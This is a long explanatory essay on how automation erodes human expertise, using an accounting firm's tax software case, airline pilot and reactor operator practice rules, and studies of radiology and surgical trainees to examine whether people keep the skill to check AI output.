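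Finally, they stopped checking FAMSyst's reports before sending them to the tax office. When the tax office had questions, an accountant called Mary pasted in the program's suggested reply. By then a proper check would have been difficult, because judging a report requires knowing the steps behind it and the current rules.

Each loss made the others harder to notice. The accountants would have run into rules they had forgotten if they had still worked through the steps, and checking the reports would sooner or later have turned up a figure they couldn't explain. They did neither, so nothing in their daily work showed them how much they no longer knew. Meanwhile, the task was becoming harder to do by hand, which gave them even more reason to rely on FAMSyst.

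A second feedback loop involved the managers. Because the program saved time and the firm's performance improved, they saw no reason to insist on training. Only the key user had to attend outside courses, and nobody tested the other accountants. The researchers' interview notes include an entry for people raising the possibility of skill loss without acting on it.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also think that FAMSyst's explanations may have encouraged reliance. Knowing that an explanation was available reassured the accountants, even though they seldom looked at one.

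### Why good results hid the problem

The earlier formula for missed cancers, *m* × (1 − *c*), also applies here, with *m* as the program's error rate and *c* as the share of its errors that the accountants catch. When *m* is tiny, *c* makes almost no visible difference to the rate of uncaught errors.

As an invented example, suppose a firm files 300 reports a year and its program gets one in 10,000 wrong. If the accountants catch 90% of the errors, the chance of seven years without a wrong report is about 98%. If they lose their skill and catch only 10%, the chance is still about 83%, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the accountants are still skilled. If the program instead got one report in 100 wrong, about two wrong reports would go out over seven years at the 90% catch rate and about 19 at the 10% rate, a difference the firm would probably notice.

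AccComp's accountants had also lost their main source of feedback. Before FAMSyst, their reports often contained errors, and they regularly had to deal with the tax authorities. With FAMSyst, the tax office asked few questions, and the program drafted most of the answers. The accountants reasonably took the absence of complaints from the tax office and auditors as a reason to trust the program, but it was no evidence that they could still do the work themselves.

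### How the firm recovered

Consultants from FAMSyst's maker fixed the immediate problem by tracing the missing allocations with a spreadsheet model and producing correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. The expertise had moved to the supplier, so AccComp could still buy it but depended on the supplier to provide it.

The accountants took longer to relearn the work. They could still open old client records in FAMSyst, so they studied its past calculations and tried to work out its rules. They risked mis-skilling, because they could have copied any mistakes the program had made. But they also studied the tax regulations and consulted colleagues in other departments. Managers organised workshops and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals so that the firm would not depend on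 one person's memory again. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

The slow recovery suggests that the accountants lacked skill and were not just making less effort. The accountants needed a long period of study and practice even after clients and the tax agency began to complain.

The firm was not clearly worse off overall. It had seven years of faster and more accurate reporting with FAMSyst, then a couple of painful years. Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency left his team unprepared. The firm later tried to add some fixed-asset automation to the new system, while spreading the knowledge more widely within the team.

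### How far one case carries

The biggest weakness is that nobody measured the accountants' skill before or after, whereas the colonoscopy studies at least counted what doctors found. Errors had been frequent at AccComp before it adopted FAMSyst, so errors after it removed the software do not by themselves show that the staff had lost skill. The accountants had also just lost their best-informed colleague. Tax rules change often, so even someone who remembered the practice of 2008 perfectly would have needed some retraining.

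Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that only four of the people they interviewed had experienced the loss first-hand. At least one of the four may never have had the skill. The 2018 paper describes an accountant who had not done fixed asset work before FAMSyst, and her quotations match those attributed to Amy in the 2023 paper. Amy's case looks like never-skilling, which the researchers' term "skill erosion" also covers. Sue is the clearest example of deskilling, since she had plenty of experience with fixed assets.

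The evidence also depends on people's memories. The accountants wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. In the 2017 interviews, the researchers avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee used it first. By 2020 they had a theory, and they assumed it was true in some of their questions. For example, they asked why FAMSyst had reduced the accountants' ability to handle complex cases. The earlier interviews therefore deserve more weight than the later ones, which the researchers used partly to validate their conclusions.

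The researchers also presented their model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. Their agreement suggests that practitioners elsewhere recognise what the model describes, but it doesn't show whether the loops work as drawn or how fast they operate.

Research on memory and practice gives better support for the basic claim. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 1998 review which found that unused skills decay, and that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. Seven years without practice very likely damaged a skill like this one. The case is therefore good evidence that a firm can lose the ability to do a task without noticing, but it can't show how common this is, because the researchers would have had little reason to write about a firm whose staff coped well.

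The case is also weaker evidence about catching a program's errors than about doing its task. No one at the firm knew of any errors in FAMSyst. The accountants would probably have missed one, though, because someone who doesn't know that the differences need allocating can't notice when a program fails to allocate them.

FAMSyst followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so applying the case to specialist AI requires a further inference. In the news report *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) calls it a "non-AI" system. Gaube and colleagues still cite the case, alongside the Polish colonoscopy study, when they warn that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it.

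Expertise lost to a learning system could be harder to recover. AccComp's accountants could rebuild FAMSyst's logic from old records and the tax rules, but endoscopists could not relearn their craft from the boxes a polyp detector draws. A learning system could also be safer, because doctors who often see a detector mark a bubble or a bit of stool have a regular reminder not to trust it blindly. A polyp detector also does only part of a task, whereas FAMSyst did nearly all of one. A loss as complete as AccComp's seems most likely where an AI is very reliable and leaves people little to do.

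Partial help may still carry risk. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), an analysis of risk scenarios for AI agents at work, attributes 97% of its scenarios of eroding capability to AI that assists people rather than replacing them. In most of these scenarios, workers stop questioning or checking what the AI produces. The scenarios describe what could go wrong, not measured losses.

The closest parallel with a real AI tool comes from radiation oncology, where staff plan cancer treatment. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that staff said their manual planning and quality checking had declined, and that they recalled near misses they had not previously linked to lost skill. This evidence is again self-reported.

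The 2018 paper proposes comparing firms that dropped the same software with similar firms that kept it. That would help only if the researchers also asked accountants in both groups to work through some cases by hand, because any loss of skill at the firms that kept the software would otherwise go unnoticed.

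## Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power require pilots and reactor operators to practise and to take tests, whereas AccComp's managers did not require most of their accountants to practise and tested none of them. Pilots also provide better evidence than the accountants did, because researchers can put them in a simulator, switch off the automation and record every deviation.

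### What the automation does and what the crew do

An autopilot moves the controls to hold a heading and altitude or to follow a route, and an autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold a speed. A flight director calculates steering commands and displays them for the pilot to follow by hand. The flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and steps through the programmed route. A separate alerting system monitors the instruments and warns the crew of failures.

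Pilots program the route, choose how much automation to use and usually fly the takeoff and landing. In between, they are supposed to check the computer's work, for instance by roughly calculating when to descend. If the automation fails, they must fly the aircraft. Senior officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time. No industry-wide analysis supports this estimate, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016).

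"Flying by hand" can therefore mean moving the controls with the flight director on, while the computer makes most of the decisions. It can also mean flying on "raw data" with the flight director off, when the pilot reads the basic instruments and works out what to do.

### Hand control and navigation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had practised raw-data flying thoroughly in early training, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. None still practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer.

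The pilots' hand-flying skills remained fairly good. Flying an arrival on raw data, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and missed an altitude by more than 300 feet five times in 48. With the automation on, they never left the course and made one such altitude error. They had more trouble breaking off a landing, and in one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

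The pilots did worse at navigation. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how the equipment worked, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

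The difference may come from practice rather than the type of skill, because these pilots had kept up more hand-flying than beacon navigation. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues that helps separate the two explanations, because its trainees stopped flying altogether for four months. The trainees kept most of their hand-eye skill but became much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. The 2014 study used volunteers and had no earlier scores for them, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

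About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by following along while the computer navigates, which would make attentive supervision a form of practice. But this is a single correlation among 16 pilots, and it could arise without any loss of skill if easily distracted pilots both let their minds wander and make more mistakes.

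### Recent practice and total experience

In the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. Each flew an approach on raw data with one engine shut down and a crosswind, then had to abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway. An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as desirable and 22% as tolerable, meaning not necessarily dangerous but no example to others. Performance depended more on how much the pilots had flown by hand recently than on their long-term manual experience. They had averaged three extended manual approaches in about 25 flights over the previous month.

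Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, which makes it harder to measure the effect of practice on skill. Comparing long-haul with short-haul crews reduces this problem, because the roster largely determines how many landings a pilot makes. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline, nearly all chosen at random. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours and 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, while the first officers had about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. After the autopilot failed, seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed outside the licensing limits on the approach.

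The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that everyday flying explains the gap, because simulator training normally covers the same content for both groups. But they report that the captains' last two simulator sessions had focused more on decision-making, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, used a better design. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of precision, and the long-haul pilots did worse. They conclude that recent practice matters more than total experience or time since flight school. Seniority is a much less likely explanation than in the earlier study, because each fleet included both ranks. But fleets differ in more than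 practice, and the study did not assign pilots different amounts of practice. The studies make a good case that recent practice helps, but they don't show how much a pilot needs.

### What the aviation regulators did

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013), a safety alert to airlines, reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. Later that year, the agency required airlines to add manoeuvres such as manually flown arrivals and stall recovery to simulator training by 2019.

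The inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA had not determined whether its advice had led to more manual flying. Only two of the nine airlines his staff visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to restrict it to "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

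The FAA gave more detailed advice in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It encouraged pilots to occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, when conditions allow. It also advised airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without scientific evidence to support them.

European guidance is more cautious about practising with passengers on board. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), notes that a 2022 FAA circular allows extensive manual flight in normal operations. The EASA document calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first, though its recommendations are not mandatory. European airlines' policies range from full automation except during takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect the automation whenever possible below a certain altitude.

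The caution has some basis. Ebbatson's thesis opens with an Airbus crew who chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in mild weather. They let the speed fall too far, landed heavily and struck the tail on the runway. EASA wants airlines to check recorded flight data to see whether manual flying is making their flights less precise, and to adjust their policies accordingly.

The binding US minimum covers much less than the advice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reports that, under the rules as of 2026, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

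### The stricter rules for reactors

According to the same paper, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to perform the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before resuming it alone.

The minimum comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, roughly a tenth of full-time work, so it should be hard to meet only for licence holders who spend most of their time on something else. Quiet shifts give little practice in handling faults, a problem Bainbridge identified with leaving operators to watch a process. To address this, the commission also requires every licence holder to pass an operating test each year, and operators to practise specified abnormal events annually, on a simulator where necessary.

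This arrangement is more complete than the pilots' landing rule because an operator can't satisfy it just by turning up. It is unclear whether it works, however. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* acknowledges that none of its evidence isolates how a change in practice affects a person's later ability to detect errors.

### Do practice hours secure skill?

Pilots can easily meet a minimum number of landings and still be out of practice at flying on raw data. At 3.4 landings in 30 days, the long-haul captains would make about ten in 90 days, over three times the US minimum. A quarter of them still went outside the limits when they had to fly the approach on raw data.

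Pilots may also practise the wrong thing. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a scale where 4 met the certification standard. According to the inspector general, 80% of them said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Most of the Boeing 747 pilots in the NASA study likewise practised with the autopilot off but the flight director on, which exercises manual control much more than judgement. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp.

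Testing is a more direct way for a regulator to check skill, but candidates must do the test without automation. One pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the inspector general's staff that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. The pass mark also matters. All the pilots in Ebbatson's study had just passed their annual licence check, including the 22% whom the examiner then rated as merely tolerable.

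The FAA's objection to quotas is reasonable while nobody knows how much practice pilots need. An airline could find out by randomly assigning pilots to fly, say, one, four or eight raw-data approaches a month in a simulator, then testing them on an unfamiliar airport six months later. It should test navigation and hand control separately, because enough practice to maintain one skill might be far too little for the other.

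### Taking over and recognising a wrong answer

Hand-flying practice prepares pilots to take over a task, whereas someone auditing a specialist AI has to recognise that an answer is wrong, often without any sign of a problem. When an autopilot disconnects, the crew know that they must fly, and the instruments quickly show them how well they are doing. An auditor may get neither the warning nor the feedback, for example when an AI misses a polyp.

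In a part of the NASA experiment that comes closer to auditing, Casner and colleagues secretly switched off the failure alerts and fed the pilots false readings.

| Hidden fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Made an error by following the fault | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| One heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
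| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases, though the rate would probably be lower in real flight, since people in a simulator expect trouble. They were worse at handling the problem once they had noticed it. The cockpit had a working altimeter, but five pilots didn't check it, and all five left their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did check it also left theirs.

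For the airspeed fault, the researchers blocked the system that feeds every airspeed indicator, so comparing the indicators could not reveal the true speed. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off four times or more. An auditor who checks one AI against another has the same problem when both have the same blind spots.

Seven of the pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is a reason to be cautious about preparing AI auditors by drilling them on a fixed list of known errors.

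Auditors must also decide whether to overrule the AI, a choice a pilot doesn't have when the autopilot quits, and they can do harm by overruling an AI that is right. Practicing the task unaided might not teach them when to accept the AI's answers, so they would need to practice on a mix of right and wrong answers, with the reference standard revealed afterwards.

Monitoring the automation and the other pilot is the part of a pilot's routine work that most resembles auditing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents it reviewed in 1994. Yet the inspector general found that only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told his staff that they did not know how to assess it beyond listening to what pilots called out. He recommended that the agency define measures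 of monitoring skill that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots. The FAA agreed to describe a monitoring pilot's duties but declined to base training on such measures.

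## Radiology and surgery trainees when machines do more of the work

The pilots in the NASA study had all learned to fly on raw data before automation took over most of the job. A trainee who works with an AI from the start may never learn to do the work without it. This failure to acquire a skill, called never-skilling, is harder to measure than deskilling, the loss of a skill already learned, because a trainee has no earlier score to compare against. Researchers have to compare trainees who learned with the AI to those who learned without it, and few have done so.

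### How a resident learns to read scans

A radiology resident is a qualified doctor training to become a radiologist. Over several years, residents look at thousands of scans, decide what each one shows and draft a report, which a senior radiologist then corrects. Accuracy in reading mammograms improves substantially with experience, as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* notes.

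Residents are more likely to discover their own mistakes if they interpret a scan before seeing the answer. Suppose a resident decides that a faint spot on a chest X-ray is only two ribs crossing, and the senior radiologist then says it is a tumour. The resident now knows that they make this mistake, and what the spot looked like when they made it. If software had marked the tumour from the start, the resident would probably have agreed and never discovered that they would have missed it.

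Machines can interfere with this process. An AI that clears normal films changes which cases reach the resident, and one that displays its findings first keeps the resident from forming an opinion independently. If a machine lets a senior doctor work without an assistant, the trainee may miss both the case and the senior doctor's corrections. Heavy workloads already leave senior radiologists less time to go through residents' reports with them.

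### Ten thousand chest films

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 500 are abnormal. It buys an AI that clears 60% of the normal X-rays, so no radiologist reads those. The last column of the table assumes the AI also clears 2% of the abnormal X-rays by mistake.

| | All films | Left after a perfect AI | Left after an AI that clears 2% of abnormal films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9,500 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
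| Abnormal | 500 | 500 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,300 | 4,290 |
| Abnormal share | 5.0% | 11.6% | 11.4% |

In the time it takes to read 1,000 films, a resident would see about 116 abnormal ones, up from 50.

When AI clears ordinary normal chest films, residents lose practice in reading them and so see less of how much healthy chests vary. The normal films that still reach residents are also a biased sample, because they presumably looked too unusual for the AI to clear. Telling these films from real disease is useful practice, but a resident who sees little else may get a distorted idea of what normal looks like.

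The resident may also learn to overestimate how often a suspicious film is abnormal. Suppose a reader catches 90% of abnormal films and wrongly calls 10% of normal ones abnormal. When 11.6% of films are abnormal, about 54% of the films this reader calls abnormal really are. At a hospital without the AI, where 5% of films are abnormal, only about 32% would be. A resident who trained on the filtered films would have to learn there that most of the films they suspect are normal.

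The ten abnormal films that the AI cleared are the bigger problem for anyone auditing it. They are the only examples in the set of what the AI misses, and no resident or senior radiologist sees them. In the earlier formula for missed cancers, *m* × (1 − *c*), the share *c* that humans catch is therefore zero for these films, however skilled the radiologists are. Residents regularly see normal films that the AI failed to clear, so they learn that it is overcautious but get no reason to doubt it when it finds nothing.

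The hospital could read a random tenth of the cleared films. That would mean reading 571 films to find one miss on average, with about a 35% chance of finding none. It would take less work to look for patients diagnosed within a year or two of a cleared film and pull the old film for teaching. That search would leave out patients whose disease was not yet apparent or who went to another hospital.

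The example describes a possible future more than present practice in the United States. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that radiologists there use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports. Doctors still make the diagnoses, so for now residents are more likely to lose the chance to form the first opinion on a scan than the chance to read it at all.

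### Tracking what residents have seen

Residents can have gaps in their experience even without AI, because they learn from whichever patients come in. *Using AI to Increase Residents’ Exposure to Important Pathologies* (McKee, 2024) describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York that used AI to find and fill these gaps. Radiologists who read scans of bones, joints and muscles listed 140 important conditions and assembled 2,885 teaching cases. GPT-4, a language model, sorted the conditions each resident had already seen. An algorithm then picked three extra cases a day, based on what the resident was missing and their year of training.

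The researchers compared these residents with 56 earlier or parallel rotations without extra cases. The number of different important conditions a resident saw rose by 114% in the first year of radiology training, 65% in the second and 113% in the third. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026), which covers what appears to be the published version of the project, reports that the AI identified gaps and suggested suitable conditions with more than 90% accuracy, and that residents saw as many real patients as before.

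These figures cover only what residents saw, so they don't show that the residents became better at recognising it, though that seems likely for a condition they would otherwise never have seen.

The method would have to change before it could prepare residents to audit an AI. It tracks conditions by name, but an AI may miss faint or unusual examples of a common condition. If a resident had seen 40 obvious lung tumours, the method would record no gap under "lung tumour", even if the AI had wrongly cleared every faint one. The teaching file would have to include the AI's known misses and track them separately.

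### Better readings with the AI on

Many studies that seem to show residents learning from AI tested them while the AI was still helping. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents at a hospital in Brescia, Italy, scored lung damage from COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using a scale of 0 to 18. The reference standard was the consensus of five experienced radiologists. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores on the screen from the start.

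The residents made smaller errors in both AI conditions. Their agreement with each other, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 is perfect), also rose, from 0.665 without AI to 0.813 when the AI's scores were always on the screen. The sets contained different films, but the AI sets don't seem to have been easier, because the five experienced radiologists had made slightly larger errors on them.

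The smaller errors benefit patients, but they don't show that the residents learned anything. Eight people who see the same suggestion will tend to agree whether or not they learn from it. The researchers did not test whether the residents read better without the AI afterwards.

The study's findings on AI errors are more relevant to auditing. The radiologists had agreed that an error of up to two points in the total score was acceptable. When the AI was off by slightly more than that, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. When it was off by more than three points, their errors levelled off at an average of about 2.8. Savardi and colleagues call this resilience, but it is partial at best. An error of 2.8 is still above the two-point limit, and the residents seem to have resisted the AI only when it was badly wrong. Their errors may not have come from following the AI, because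 a film that is hard for the software to score may also be hard for a resident. To separate the two explanations, other residents would have to score the same films without AI.

Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, contrasts the Polish colonoscopy study with a report, apparently the Italian study, that residents' error rates improved with AI. The findings are compatible because the Polish figures come from procedures with the AI off and the Italian figures from readings with it on, so the same doctor could show both effects. Laurah Turner, a dean at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that nobody had yet done a properly matched comparison.

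Other results need the same caution. The four residents in *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training* found 58% of fractures without AI and 77% with it, and the most experienced hardly benefited. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of RADHawk, software that offers residents relevant reference material as they work. Residents with RADHawk finished each report 162 seconds faster and had 14% better accuracy scores. Li and colleagues point out that the residents still had the tool during the test, so the trial doesn't show what they would have retained without it.

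### Readings after the AI is gone

In another experiment, eight other residents first read 150 chest X-rays unaided, and the researchers split them into two groups of similar ability. One group read the next 200 films with AI detection software as a second reader, while the other read the same films unaided. Both groups then read a final 150 films without the software.

While the software was on, the residents using it found 53% of the abnormalities, compared with 43% in the other group. In the final unaided test, the residents who had used the software found 44% and the other group found 46%. So working with the software had neither taught them anything measurable nor harmed them.

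The experiment had only four residents in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way on the final comparison, and the true margin is wider because each resident's readings tend to resemble one another. Two hundred films are also a tiny part of a residency. The result is good evidence that an AI's marks do not quickly make residents better readers, but it provides little evidence about the effect of using an AI every day for four or five years.

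Studies that used AI to teach trainees have had better results. Li and colleagues describe a randomised study by Lyu and colleagues in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had studied alone scored an average of 38 out of 100, compared with 52 for those who had studied with computer-aided diagnosis and 54 for those taught in person by an expert. In a larger 18-month trial by Chen and colleagues at several hospitals, AI-assisted training and specialist teaching without AI both led to more accurate diagnosis of thyroid nodules than conventional training did.

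Two studies of medical students had different results. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, reports that students who trained with AI got better at spotting hip fractures, especially if they had started out weak. Another group trained with AI on chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The hip fracture group practised on 100 cases and the chest X-ray group on only 15, and a chest X-ray can show many more kinds of problem. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, a 2026 randomised study, students trained with AI to find tooth decay scored about the same as those trained conventionally.

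Feedback is the simplest explanation for the gains. A resident studying alone gets little correction, so software that supplies some helps. Teaching by a person still seems to add something. In a 2026 trial, *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, all groups of first-year residents had the same study time, and those whose teachers discussed the AI's material with them scored highest.

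Practice without AI advice also improves accuracy, but slowly. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 inexperienced readers studied 3,000 labelled images, and their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. With AI assistance, it rose immediately to 75.8%. A busy department that cares only about today's readings would skip the 3,000 images, much as the accountants at AccComp stopped working through the steps that FAMSyst did for them.

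None of this tests never-skilling. The trials mostly added AI to teaching, whereas the worry is that AI will replace the work residents learn from. Li and colleagues also note that the randomised studies are small and short and do not measure retention. A better test would follow residents who use AI daily for most of their training and then score them without it, as researchers have done with programmers over a much shorter period. It should include films that the AI gets wrong and score those separately.

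### Making residents commit first

The opinion piece *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) proposes that trainees interpret a scan on their own before seeing the AI's answer, and that teachers go through cases the AI got wrong.

The experiment with 150 final films is relevant to the first proposal because the residents who had AI also used it as a second reader. They learned no more than residents without AI, so reading first is unlikely to be enough to speed up learning. It may still protect trainees' own judgement, which is Wu's main aim, and the residents who used the software finished no worse than the others.

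Reading first also gives the hospital a running measure of *c*, if the software records the resident's answer before showing its own. Once the reference standard is known, the hospital can count how many of the AI's misses the resident had found unaided. It needs this number to judge its verification capacity, and residents should be doing most of the work of collecting it anyway. But reading first uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, so a department under pressure will be tempted to let residents see the AI's answer first.

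Nan Liu, the Duke-NUS researcher, would go further and not let students use AI as a clinical tool until they can show that they reason well without it. They would then practise finding and correcting its errors, and only later work with it routinely. Liu and his colleagues think never-skilling has three parts: trainees don't acquire the reasoning, don't learn when to trust an AI and don't learn to notice their own uncertainty. If they are right, time without AI can help trainees learn to reason but can't teach them when to trust an AI, because they have to use one to learn that.

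Li and colleagues recommend a supervised rotation in which residents read a set of cases both with and without AI and record each time they accept, modify or override its suggestion. Teachers would discuss the disagreements with them, and the hospital would use the same records to monitor how well the AI performs locally. *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course* describes a 2026 trial in which residents see an AI give different answers for two views of the same thyroid nodule, and a teacher helps them work out why. This teaches them to treat inconsistent answers as a sign of error, which they can notice without knowing the right answer. The method would not help when the AI gives the same wrong answer for both views.

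In *Tool or Teammate?*, Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) also discuss protecting time for practice without AI. They argue that the decision to bring AI into medical training should depend on who is accountable, not on what the AI can do. This principle is reasonable for a doctor who signs the report, but a doctor can be accountable for an error they had no realistic chance of catching.

These proposals all come from people with teaching experience and are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that any of them produces better auditors.

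### Surgeons who can operate alone

The best-documented case of trainees losing practice to a machine involves surgical robots, which were not AI. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared how trainees learn open and robotic surgery. He did two years of fieldwork at five sites and an interview study covering 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

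In open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant. A trainee begins by helping with simple tasks and takes on more of the operation as the senior surgeon comes to trust them. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls the camera and instruments from a console and can do nearly all of the operation alone. Letting a trainee take over makes the operation slower. Beane found that trainees in robotic surgery had a much smaller role in the work, and that the approved way of learning by gradually doing more no longer worked for most of them.

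Only a minority of surgical trainees became competent in robotic surgery, through three workarounds that Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised in robotic surgery early and got less general training as a result. They rehearsed away from patients, for example on simulators or by watching recorded operations, although their profession valued practice on real cases. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although the rules called for close supervision. Hospitals did not punish or forbid any of this.

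The workarounds show that a training programme can appear to work while failing most of its trainees. The hospital still had residents in the operating theatre, and some became good surgeons. But they succeeded partly by working on patients with less supervision, and their success made it easier to overlook the trainees the programme had failed.

Beane observed and interviewed people but did not score trainees' operating skill in a standard test, so his study doesn't show how large the gap was. The robot made no decisions, and it affected training by letting one expert do work that used to take two people. AI could have a similar effect in radiology if software drafts the report and the senior radiologist corrects it, because the resident's draft would then have no purpose except training.

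Lost practice is easier to replace in radiology than in surgery. A resident can read last year's film without risk to the patient, and the right answer is often known by then, whereas a trainee surgeon can't repeat last year's operation. A radiology department that loses its residents' everyday practice to AI could replace much of it with stored films, as NYU did with its teaching cases, provided it pays for residents' and teachers' time.

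### Whether the supply of trainees has shrunk

Expertise would also disappear if hospitals trained fewer radiologists or young doctors avoided the field. But the available American figures suggest that the field is growing. Eadicicco reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with an average of 3% for all occupations. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that AI would soon replace them. The trade news site AuntMinnie reported a jump in training positions in interventional radiology at the 2026 Match, which annually assigns American medical graduates to residencies.

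These figures don't support the claim that the training pipeline has shrunk, but they are indirect. Job numbers mostly reflect doctors who trained years ago. Interventional radiologists perform procedures guided by images, so demand for those posts is weak evidence of how many doctors want to spend their careers reading images. The number of posts also doesn't show how much reading each resident does without AI.

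Staffing could also change quickly. Semafor reports that the head of New York City's public hospital system, the largest in the United States, told a conference that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulators allowed it. He said AI was already better than people at spotting breast cancer. If the system did this, its residents would have fewer senior radiologists to correct them, even if it kept every training post.

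## Reading cervical slides after a virus test replaced most of them

Radiology residents still have plenty of scans to read, but the people who read cervical slides in England and Australia lost most of their slides within a few years, when both countries began testing every sample for a virus first. The test is a laboratory test, not an AI, and it detects an infection, while the readers look for abnormal cells. But this is a rare case of a machine taking over most of a profession's work across whole countries.

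### From the microscope to the virus test

In the older method, a nurse or doctor brushes cells from the cervix, the neck of the womb, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A trained screener examines the whole slide under a microscope in overlapping sweeps. *Cervical screening*, the guidance for laboratories in England's National Health Service (NHS), updated in July 2025, describes what the screener looks for. The main sign is an abnormal nucleus, and one abnormal cell on the slide is enough to report. Readers grade most abnormal cells as low-grade if the nucleus is less than half as wide as the cell, and high-grade if it is more than half as wide. Inflamed or ageing cells can look much the same as diseased ones.

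If the screener finds nothing, a colleague quickly re-examines the slide for at least 60 seconds. Slides that look abnormal go to more senior staff.

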